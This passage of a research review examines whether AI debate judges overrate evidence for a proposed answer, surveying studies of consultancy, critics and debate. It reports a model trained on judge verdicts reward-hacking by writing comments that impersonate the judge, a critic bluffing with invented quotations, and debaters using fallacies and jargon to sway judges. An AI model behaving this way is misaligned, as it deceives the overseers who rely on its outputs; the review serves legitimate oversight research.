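- They overlooked qualities that the rubric did not mention.
- They gave similar scores on criteria that should have been separate.

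The second error most resembles hindsight bias. A model acting as a judge may treat the one route it has seen to an answer as the only reasonable one, as a juror may after seeing an invention. Rewritten responses that exploited this error fooled one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, more than 45% of the time. Reasoning models were generally more accurate but also easier to mislead in these ways.

Despite its title, the study does not test the curse of knowledge in the usual sense, because nobody asked the judges to reproduce a less informed judgment. The judges were right to use a correct reference, but treating resemblance to it as a sign of quality caused the harm.

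## Whether a proposed answer looks better supported to the judge of an AI debate

In the hindsight experiments, people who knew an answer overestimated how clearly the evidence had pointed to it. The judge of an AI debate also weighs evidence after seeing a proposed answer. No published experiment appears to measure hindsight bias in such a judge, so the claim that judges show it is an inference from research on other tasks.

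Suppose a lift has stopped between floors, and a judge must decide from its maintenance log whether the brake or the motor failed. An AI system proposes the brake. The inference has four steps:

1. The judge learns the proposed answer before she has finished reading the log.
2. She reads the log with the brake in mind. An entry about slow stops seems important, and she passes over one about high power use.
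3. She concludes that the log points to the brake more strongly than a blinded judge would think.
4. She cannot correct for this, because she does not know how the log would have looked to her without the proposal.

Fischhoff's experiments support this sequence for outcomes that people believe. His readers rated facts as more relevant when the facts fitted the outcome they had read about, and his warned quiz participants failed to correct their estimates. But he had told both groups that the outcome or answer was true. A debater only claims that the brake failed, and the judge knows that the claim may be wrong. The inference depends on whether such a claim can still change how she reads the log.

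### When a different reading is a mistake

The judge has to keep two things apart: how likely it is that the brake failed, and how strongly the log supports that answer. They are related by

odds after reading the log = odds before × strength of the log

The log's entries might be twice as probable if the brake failed as if the motor did. If both failures were equally likely beforehand, the judge should then put the odds of a brake failure at 2 to 1, or 67%. If the proposed answer makes the entries seem three times as probable instead, she ends at 75%.

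The proposal can also be evidence itself. A system that picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 4. A judge who correctly reads the log as favoring that answer 2 to 1, and who trusts the system's 80% rate, should reach 8 to 1, or 89%. If seeing the proposal also makes her overrate the log at 3 to 1, she reaches 12 to 1, or 92%, because she has counted the proposal twice. In a consultancy experiment where the consultant argues for the right answer half the time, the proposal alone leaves the odds unchanged, so the judge has no reason to become more confident until she has heard an argument.

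A judge who sees more support for a proposed answer than a blinded judge does is sometimes right, because the proposal may help her notice a connection between two entries that the blinded judge missed. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, since a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. To find out whether proposals help or mislead the judge, a researcher has to look at right and wrong ones separately. Seeing a proposal helps her if it raises the apparent support for right answers only, and misleads her if it raises the apparent support for wrong answers just as much.

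### From a known answer to a claimed one

The formula that Camerer and colleagues used for the curse of knowledge gives a rough idea of how much the difference between knowing and hearing a claim might matter. In that formula, people who try to reproduce an uninformed view p are pulled a fraction w of the way towards what they themselves now believe. Someone who knows an answer gives it a probability of 1. Someone who has heard a claim gives it a lower probability, c, so

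estimate of the uninformed view = w · c + (1 − w) · p

Suppose blinded judges would put the chance that the brake failed at 40%, and w is .2, about the value on Fischhoff's quiz. A judge who knows from an inspection that the brake failed would estimate the blinded view at 52%. If she has only heard it from a system that is right 80% of the time, her own belief, c, rises to about 73% and her estimate of the blinded view to about 47%, so the bias is roughly half as large. If the system is right only half the time, c stays at 40% and the bias disappears. Nobody has tested whether the formula holds for claims, but it shows why a judge's doubts could prevent the bias.

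Two experiments suggest that believing an answer affects hindsight bias. Hasher and colleagues disrupted the bias when they succeeded in discrediting an answer. In an experiment with 292 people, Kreis and colleagues had two groups estimate the populations of countries and then showed both groups the same numbers. Only the group that took the numbers for populations showed hindsight bias; the other group took them for film budgets.

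A debate judge's doubts are weaker than either of these. She may doubt that the proposed answer is correct, but nobody has discredited it, and she can't dismiss it as irrelevant, as she could a film budget, because it answers the question she is considering.

Doubting a proposed answer somewhat may reduce its influence on a judge without removing it. Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, ran four experiments in which they presented the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor, a value with no bearing on the right answer. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their estimates. It made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer, so knowing that a debater is an AI system may not protect a judge either. However, these were numerical estimates, and a number can shift an estimate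 without changing how anyone reads a body of evidence.

The preprint *Assimilation to External Cues* treats anchoring, advice taking and hindsight bias as distinct but related. A proposal that the judge is free to reject is most like advice. The preprint's analysis of existing data found that researchers can measure advice taking reliably, hindsight bias moderately well and anchoring poorly. If that holds for debates, an experimenter could identify fairly quickly which judges are easily swayed by a proposal, but would have more trouble identifying those whose reading of the evidence it distorts.

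### Explaining a claim makes it more believable

The best reason to expect that merely claiming an answer is true makes it look better supported comes from outside the hindsight literature. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people explained how something could be true or imagined that it was. Afterwards they were more confident that it was true, although nobody had told them so.

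Koehler's explanation is that people do such a task by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and checking how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. While doing so, they represent the problem and evaluate the evidence differently, look for different information, and give less consideration to other reasonable possibilities. Any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true should therefore have the same effect.

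A judge who checks a debater's claim that the brake failed can easily start by assuming that it did and asking whether the log fits. She is then asking whether the brake could have failed, rather than whether the brake or the motor did, so she searches for entries about braking. She finds slow stops, which a faulty brake would explain. But a failing motor might explain them equally well, in which case they don't favor either answer. She will notice this only if she also assumes that the motor failed and reads the log again.

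Koehler's account supports the inference better than the hindsight experiments do, because it doesn't require the judge to believe the proposal at the outset. For a system that is right half the time, the formula above implies no bias before any argument, but Koehler's account implies some as soon as the judge starts checking the proposal.

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, proposed a simpler mechanism, in which an event seems more likely just because it has become easier to imagine. In one of two experiments designed to demonstrate this, he asked students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the coming presidential election. If this mechanism is right, a vivid account of the brake failing should sway a debate judge more than a dry one. Under the other mechanism, treating the claim as true is enough, so a bare proposal could sway her too.

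People in these experiments usually produced their own explanations, while a judge mostly reads someone else's. Tešić and Hahn report that being given an explanation also consistently increases people's confidence in what it explains. A judge may distrust an explanation from a debater who is trying to win. But people can become less convinced when they find it hard to think of an explanation, and a judge who is given one avoids that difficulty.

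These findings concern people's confidence in a claim, which is not quite the same as their view of the evidence. A judge could become more confident that the brake failed and still rate the log correctly as evidence. Some of the extra confidence may also be reasonable, since someone who manages to explain a claim has learned that an explanation exists.

### Judges and consultants on COVID-19 claims

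In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report how far an AI system's case moves human judges. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

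Each judge first recorded an answer and a confidence rating. In 448 consultancy sessions, the judge then spent three rounds with a single consultant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued for the right answer about half the time. In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In both formats, the judge could question the systems, and the systems could cite reference sources.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the consultancies. The fall in the consultancies was small because many shifts toward the correct answer and many away from it mostly cancelled out.

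| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant argued for | Sessions | Judges who ended with the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 81.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

Only 49.3% of judges who started out right stayed right after a consultant argued for a wrong answer, while 74.7% of judges who started out wrong switched after a consultant argued for the right one. Across the 223 sessions in which the consultant disagreed with the judge, about 60% of judges switched to the consultant's answer. These figures from the table seem to contradict Rahman and colleagues' statement that disagreement often made judges resist.

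In the same figures, a consultant's support raised judges' agreement about as much for wrong answers as for right ones. When the consultant defended a right answer, judges held that answer in 62% of sessions before the consultant spoke and 84% afterwards, a gain of 22 percentage points. For wrong answers the share rose from 39% to 63%, a gain of 23 points. The 63% is the false positive rate, so judges ended up endorsing the wrong answer in most sessions where a consultant defended one.

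The gains are almost equal partly because consultants arguing for wrong answers had more judges left to win over. Among judges who disagreed with their consultant at first, consultants arguing for the right answer were clearly more persuasive. The judges could therefore tell good cases from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough for consultancy to make them more accurate.

The judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score for their final confidence was .335 after consultancy and .231 after debate. The consultancy score is worse than the .25 they would have received by answering 50% every time. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong became more confident by 20.0 points in consultancy and 9.9 in debate.

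### Why these figures do not isolate hindsight bias

All this shows that one-sided advocacy influences judges, including when it is wrong. At least four processes could be responsible:

- The consultant cited facts that the judge had not known. Two AI models that classified the arguments found conflicting evidence to be the consultants' most common strategy, in 43% to 56% of claims.
- The consultant argued skilfully and made weak evidence sound strong.
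- The judge deferred to a system that seemed to know the research, without weighing the evidence at all.
- The judge had the consultant's answer in mind and therefore saw more support for it in the evidence than a blinded judge would have seen.

Only the last of these four processes resembles hindsight bias. To measure it, Rahman and colleagues would have needed judges who read the same evidence without knowing which answer anyone was defending. Their judges gave their first answers before seeing any of the evidence, so those answers cannot serve as the comparison. The change between the first and final answers combines all four processes.

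Trust seems to have played a part. When judges started out right and faced a consultant who was wrong, sceptical judges stayed right in 60.9% of 64 sessions, but mainstream judges did so in only 39.5% of 76. Hindsight bias gives no obvious reason for this difference. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to believe a system that cites scientific papers. Because the same people judged several claims each, the percentages are less precise than they would be if every session had a different judge.

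Debate does not isolate the effect either. The judges saw both answers, so neither answer had the advantage of being the only one shown, but they also heard facts and arguments from both sides. Any of these could have improved their accuracy.

Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges. Qwen2.5-7B was 70.7% accurate after debate and about 52% accurate after consultancy, 19 points lower. A judge that believed every consultant would have scored about 50%. The model may have accepted almost everything it read, or it may have been guessing, and overall accuracy cannot show which.

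### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

If seeing a proposed answer distorts how people read evidence, they should do better when they study the evidence before seeing the answer. Researchers who work on AI assistance have compared the two orders for practical reasons.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI system. They tested several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people's habit of accepting a suggestion quickly. One design made people decide before they saw the system's suggestion. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most.

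In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI. This was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so the radiologists had become more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

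These results would fit the idea that seeing a proposed answer changes how people read the evidence, but commitment would also explain them. A radiologist who has written "no fracture" may defend that finding because it is hers. A third group that studied the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer, but recorded nothing, could separate the two explanations. If this group resisted wrong advice as well as those who wrote their findings down, the cause would be seeing the X-ray before the answer. If it did no better than people who saw the answer immediately, the cause would be commitment.

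In the flood study by Kneer and Skoczeń, making an early estimate did little to protect people's judgments once they had learned the outcome. But the outcome was a fact, whereas the radiologists received only an opinion, and people may find it easier to keep their first view when they hear an opinion.

All the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study gave an answer before seeing the consultant's case. If committing to an answer makes people harder to persuade, consultants might have swayed even more judges if the judges had not answered first. But the judges' first answers rested on general beliefs about COVID-19, which may be easier to give up than a finding based on an X-ray.

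### Models that repeat an earlier answer

One result already gives reason to doubt the inference for AI judges. Jhang found no positive hindsight bias in recent models even when they learned that an outcome was true, so a mere claim might be expected to have less effect. But Jhang's stories were only about a sentence long, which left little evidence to reinterpret. Christian and Mazor used older models and longer disputes, and found that relabelling one party as the user changed a model's support for that party even though the content stayed the same.

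Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied another way an earlier answer can influence a model. A judge model saw a yes-or-no question, another model's answer, and a related follow-up question, and had to predict how the other model would answer the follow-up. For example, the first question might be "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and the follow-up "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Hong and Roth describe a common failure in which the judge just repeats the first answer.

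Adding the other model's explanation of its answer generally made two judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, less likely to repeat the first answer. The reduction was largest, at 20 to 30 percentage points, where GPT-4 had answered the first question wrongly and an AI model had written the follow-up. For follow-ups that reversed an assumption in the original question, the explanation made almost no difference when GPT-4's first answer was wrong, but across all cases it reduced repetition by about 20 to 24 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 to 8 for GPT-4.1.

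Repeating the first answer can be correct. A model that thinks a cheetah could not outrun a car should also say it could not outrun a sports car. The judge was also predicting the other model's answer rather than the truth, so repeating a wrong answer could be a good prediction. The judges saw the first answer in every condition, so there is no baseline from judges who had not seen it. Hong and Roth's results show that a judge model can use an answer in the prompt as a shortcut, but they reveal little about whether that answer makes evidence look stronger.

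Explanations that weaken an answer's influence on the judge seem to contradict Koehler, but the difference probably lies in their purpose. These explanations often stated a rule that the judge could apply to the follow-up, such as which conditions had to hold, and the rule sometimes led to a different answer. A debater's explanation is meant to make one answer win.

Hong and Roth's human participants came closer to the pattern Koehler describes. With explanations, the average confidence of 28 volunteers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Plausible details in the explanations sometimes led volunteers to abandon correct predictions. The volunteers saw the explanations in a later phase of the study, so practice may account for part of the added confidence.

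### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would hold the evidence fixed and vary only what else the judge knows. Each question would have a known solution, two possible answers to choose between, and a short file of evidence. Someone who doesn't know which answer the AI system will propose should compile the file, because a debater that chooses its own quotations also changes the evidence. Half the proposed answers would be wrong, and the judges would know that proportion.

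The experimenter would assign judges at random to at least four groups:

| Group | What the judge receives with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Blinded | The question and both possible answers, with neither marked |
| Answer shown | The same, with one answer marked as the AI system's proposal |
| Answer and warning | The marked answer and a description of the bias, with no advice against overcorrecting |
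| Answer and opponent | The marked answer and a case for the other answer, using only facts from the file |

All the judges would rate how strongly the file as a whole supports each answer, and how relevant each item in it is. Only then would they say which answer they believe. Asking about support and belief separately matters because a judge might sensibly trust the proposal and still be able to rate the file as a blinded judge would. The main measure is again a subtraction, made once for right proposals and once for wrong ones:

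added support = (mean support for the proposed answer when judges see the proposal) − (mean support for the same answer among blinded judges)

If this figure is about zero for both right and wrong proposals, a mere claim does not make evidence look stronger, and results like those of Rahman and colleagues must come from new facts, persuasion or deference. If it is positive only for right proposals, the proposal helps judges find real support. A positive figure for wrong proposals would be the first direct evidence that a mere claim makes evidence look stronger, as the inference predicts.

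The proposer gives no argument in this design, because an argument would reintroduce persuasion. Another group of judges could see the proposal with a supporting argument, to show how much the argument adds. A further group could be told that the marked answer is definitely correct, on questions where it is. Comparing that group with judges who see the same answer as a proposal would measure how much of ordinary hindsight bias remains when judges don't know the answer is correct.

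Judges who hear an opponent need the same kind of control as jurors who hear a lawyer's rival account. Some blinded judges should read the opponent's case as an unsigned note. If the note lowers their ratings as much as it lowers the ratings of judges who saw the proposal, the opponent's case is persuasive but does not remove the bias.

An experiment with human judges would have to be large. If a claimed answer has half the effect of a known one, the experiment would need around 400 judges in each group, as many as a good test of Fischhoff's warning would have needed. Detecting a warning that halves that smaller effect would take nearly 1,600 in each group. Fewer judges would be needed if each rated many files, but they might then work out what the experimenter is comparing.

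AI judges make the experiment much cheaper, because the same model can rate the same file under all four conditions in separate conversations. The number of different files limits precision, since running one file a thousand times shows only how the model treats that file. The questions would also have to be new, so that the model could not have learned the solutions in training.

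## Whether an opponent can undo the effect

Suppose, for illustration, that arguing for an answer makes the evidence for it look 1.5 times as strong as it is. Nobody has measured this figure. Say the log of the stopped lift supports a brake failure and a motor failure equally. If one AI system argues for the brake, the judge's odds on a brake failure become 1.5 to 1, so she puts its chance at 60% instead of 50%.

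If an opponent argues equally well for the motor, the evidence for the motor also looks 1.5 times as strong. The odds are then 1.5 to 1.5, which brings her back to 50%, although she still overrates the support for each answer.

A critic who only denies that the brake failed offers no rival answer that could gain support in this way, so the critic has to supply evidence against brake failure strong enough to cancel the factor of 1.5. If that evidence has a strength of only 1.2, the judge's estimate is still about 56%. If it seems to have a strength of 3, her estimate falls to 33%, which is further from the truth than it was without a critic.

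Rival arguments can also fail to cancel out. If the case for the motor multiplies the motor's support by only 1.2, the judge again ends at about 56%. If a faulty door sensor was a third possible cause, as likely as the other two, equally strong arguments for the brake and the motor would raise each of them from 33% to 37.5% and lower the sensor to 25%. The debate would then make the right answer look less likely if the sensor was the actual cause.

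An opponent could also name the bias, for example by telling the judge that she is reading the log with the brake in mind. Researchers have tested opponents who refute an answer or argue for a rival one, but apparently not opponents who name hindsight bias. Their studies measured verdicts, so a fall in over-endorsement may reflect a good new argument rather than a more accurate reading of the original evidence.

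### Early trials of debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Several of the first experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Alicia Parrish and others found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and others had more success with skilled human debaters, though not with GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others got good results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, while Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and others reported mixed results on tasks where the debaters had no extra information.

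According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many errors in Michael's consultancies, which used human consultants, arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

These trials provide little evidence about hindsight bias. When a judge cannot see the passage, an opponent can help just by quoting what the other side left out, which supplies missing evidence rather than correcting a distorted reading. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakened when judges could see the passage. They also argue that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is.

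### A critic who attacks the answer

Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems. Their judges always saw the whole task and the proposed answer, and their proposers defended solutions they had worked out themselves. A second copy of the proposer's model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge, always a weaker model, decided whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdict against hidden tests or an answer key.

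The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The table shows the percentage of each judge's verdicts in which it accepted a wrong answer.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
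| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13.3 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 16.0 | 27.7 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 11.3 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 14.9 |

Debate reduced over-endorsement by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy on the first three pairings, but gave no benefit on the other two. Where debate helped, wrongful rejections of good answers stayed about level or fell slightly.

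The figures that Elasky and colleagues call false positive rates are shares of all verdicts. As a share of wrong answers, over-endorsement is much higher. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's solutions were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong ones after consultancy and 33% after debate. For Claude Opus, the figures are about 70% and 47%. The critic helped a good deal, but a judge who accepts a third or half of wrong answers is still a poor safeguard.

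Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who read one critique reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The single critique also cost about a quarter to a half as much to run. If this holds elsewhere, an opponent is useful mainly for raising one good objection, and further debate adds little once the judge has heard it.

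#### What there was to undo

Comparing the answer-alone and consultancy columns shows what the proposer's one-sided defence added. On the puzzles, it led judges to accept more wrong answers, especially Claude Opus 4.5, whose share rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. It also led them to reject fewer right answers. Claude Opus 4.5's wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of verdicts to 2.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 10.8% to 0.8%, so both judges made fewer errors overall.

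The defence made little difference on the programming problems, so the critic for the larger Qwen model had hardly any effect to undo. It mostly corrected mistakes that the judge already made when it saw only the solution. Seeing the solution may have caused some of those mistakes, but the experiment can't show this because no judge assessed the task without a proposed answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 is also an exception to the general tendency to over-endorse. When it saw only the answer, it wrongly rejected more solutions than it wrongly accepted. Adding one critique made it accept 33.3 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. A critic can make a judge more likely to accept solutions because the critic is free to agree with them. This critic agreed with about half of the wrong solutions, so the judge saw further support for those instead of an argument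 against them.

In earlier experiments on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the false positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% for the answer alone. They blamed the benchmark because some of its tests rejected programs that satisfied the written instructions, so a judge rightly convinced by a good defence was counted as having accepted a wrong answer. Their review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The explanation is plausible, although it comes from the team whose method had performed badly.

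#### Why the critic failed on two pairings

Elasky and colleagues think that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. The critic for gpt-oss was slightly worse at this than its judge was when working from the answer alone, and the critic for the smaller Qwen model was less than one point better.

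The team had a Claude Opus model review samples of the judges' verdicts to find out what they did with the objections. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had checked for itself in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases. With a critic present, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%. Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop. These judges summarised the critic's objection as one more opinion, whereas the judges in the successful pairings kept checking in nearly all cases.

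A critic can identify a real error and still fail to convince the judge. In one programming problem, the proposed program printed 4 when the input was zero, but the correct output was 1. The critic named zero as the input that would break the program, though it misreported what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrongly claimed, in a table, that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

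On another problem, a program had to build a tree of *n* points whose branches added up to a given total. The program accepted totals as low as *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge checked the supplied examples and approved the program. After the critic stated the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried a small case that neither debater had mentioned, and found the error.

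The reviews also come closest to a published observation of how hindsight bias would arise in a debate. In 89% to 100% of wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the examples. In one consultancy, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that a grid consisted of four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. The judge rechecked rows that the consultant had checked, then approved a grid with 165 wrong cells. The judge did not test the rule on a training example that would have disproved it. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic raised an objection about duplicated copies and then dropped it, but the judge tested the objection against all five examples and rejected the answer.

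Koehler's account of explanation would predict this. But all the judges the reviewers examined had seen the proposed answer, and a judge without it might have invented a wrong rule of its own. No human checked the reviewing model's labels, so the large differences between judges are more reliable than any single percentage.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general law, and the two conditions failed together, so we can't tell whether a judge who checked everything would have gained from a mediocre critic. Another test supports the idea that the gap in ability matters. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3 on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The advantage shrank because the stronger judge already did well in consultancy, while the debate verdicts were about as good as before.

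### An opponent with a rival answer

The critics in these experiments did not have to offer their own solution, whereas Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater an answer to defend in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each question had one true and one false statement about a scientific or technological development. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or went no further than exploratory research.

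The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. Each participant chose a statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended one statement. They then chose again. Two of the groups that read debates later discussed the question, either with other people or with two AI models. For these two groups, the table shows accuracy before that discussion.

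| Group | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after debate or consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human accuracy and consultancy does not. Their main comparison is weaker than it looks, because the debate group's accuracy started 10 points lower. If everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed between the two statements, accuracy would have been about 50% in both groups, a gain of almost 9 points for the debate group and a loss of about one for the consultancy group.

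How much a debate improves a group's accuracy depends on the group's starting accuracy. Suppose, using invented rates, that a debate leads 45% of people who start wrong to switch to the right answer and 25% of people who start right to switch to the wrong one. A group that starts at 41.3% correct then gains 16 points, about what Carro and colleagues found. A group that starts at 51.25% correct, as the consultancy group did, gains only 9 points with the same switching rates.

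The final accuracies partly avoid this problem, and debate is still ahead by about 9 points. But judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80. With groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate.

The two debate groups that started near 50% provide better support, with gains of 11 and 4 points. Neither gain was significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but all three debate groups improved, by roughly 10 points on average. The result also agrees with the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which the debate and consultancy sessions started within two points of each other. Debate between rival answers probably helps people, but by rather less than the headline figure of 16 points.

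Language models did not benefit in the same way:

- GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate.
- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, which was not a significant change, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, which was.
- Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little to gain because they had already learned most of the facts in training. That explains a small improvement better than a loss. If two opposing arguments were equally persuasive, a judge that started with the right answer would have no reason to abandon it. The false argument must often have persuaded Gemma at least as much as the true one, or else Gemma must have failed to use what it had learned.

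The team also instructed some of the judge models to hold a mistaken general belief about the subject. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given such a belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Hearing both sides seems to have given these judges more material to defend their assigned belief. The instructions also asked them to change their minds if the reasons were good enough, so the result may partly reflect how a model handles conflicting instructions.

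A second consultant is a poor substitute for an opponent. Elasky and colleagues had two copies of a model solve a programming problem independently and each defend its own solution to a judge. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse. Two copies of one model will often reach the same answer, and the judge then gets two arguments for it.

### When one side is more persuasive

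Two rival arguments cancel out only if they gain about equally. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses a style designed to exploit weaknesses in human judgment. For each of four detective stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the same evidence and could not invent facts.

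In each manipulated version, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to steer the judge with early information, use logical fallacies, add professional-sounding jargon, or run longer. Half of these versions favoured the side accusing the culprit, and half favoured its opponent. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for naming the culprit.

The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), even though an opponent was present throughout. For a judge who would otherwise be at 50%, that means odds of about 1.4 to 1, close to the invented factor of 1.5. The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant by itself, so the study does not show which styles work.

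The study's design limits how far the result applies to real debates. Before the human study, Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already passed this screening, and an average attempt might have a smaller effect.

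The opponent was also at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues left its speeches unchanged from the original debate. It could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, and it was answering a version of the argument that the judge never read. The experiment shows that the presence of an opponent alone does not cancel the effect of a persuasive style. An opponent who noticed the style and replied to it might do better.

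Hindsight bias was not among the biases tested, though anchoring is related to it. A result on speaking order could matter more for a judge who hears a proposal before anything else. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. The difference could reflect an advantage for the answer that comes first, but it could also mean that two of the mysteries were easier, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two.

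### Debaters trained to win

Elasky, Carro and Liu all used debaters that had not been trained to beat their judge. Developers who adopted debate would probably train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which would reward debaters for exploiting the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues studied this with mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When a model learns to earn good verdicts without doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking.

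In the version without an opponent, the model proposed solutions, the judge gave eight verdicts on each, and the model learned from the share that accepted it. The model soon found ways to get solutions accepted without doing the mathematics. About 90% of its solutions used such methods by 30% of the way through training, for example by including comments written as if by the judge, and nearly all did by 60% of the way through. The judge's assessments became shorter and more superficial, and its verdicts matched the truth less and less.

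In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, rewarded by the share of the judge's verdicts that rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the proposer did not develop the habit of impersonating the judge. The proposer's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, a modest gain over the 72.6% reached without a critic and below the 77.3% reached by a model trained with the answer key. The greater benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

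This is the best evidence that a critic can keep one-sided persuasion in check while the persuader is getting better at it. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect that critics would exploit the judge by default without some such restriction. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

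A critic that always attacks is also less informative than one that can agree. In most runs the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it received no reward when the judge accepted a solution. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

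The judge's ability made a large difference. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic resorted to bluffing, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question. The judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the verdicts more reliable again. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from replies, but their debaters had not learned to bluff, which left less for a reply to expose.

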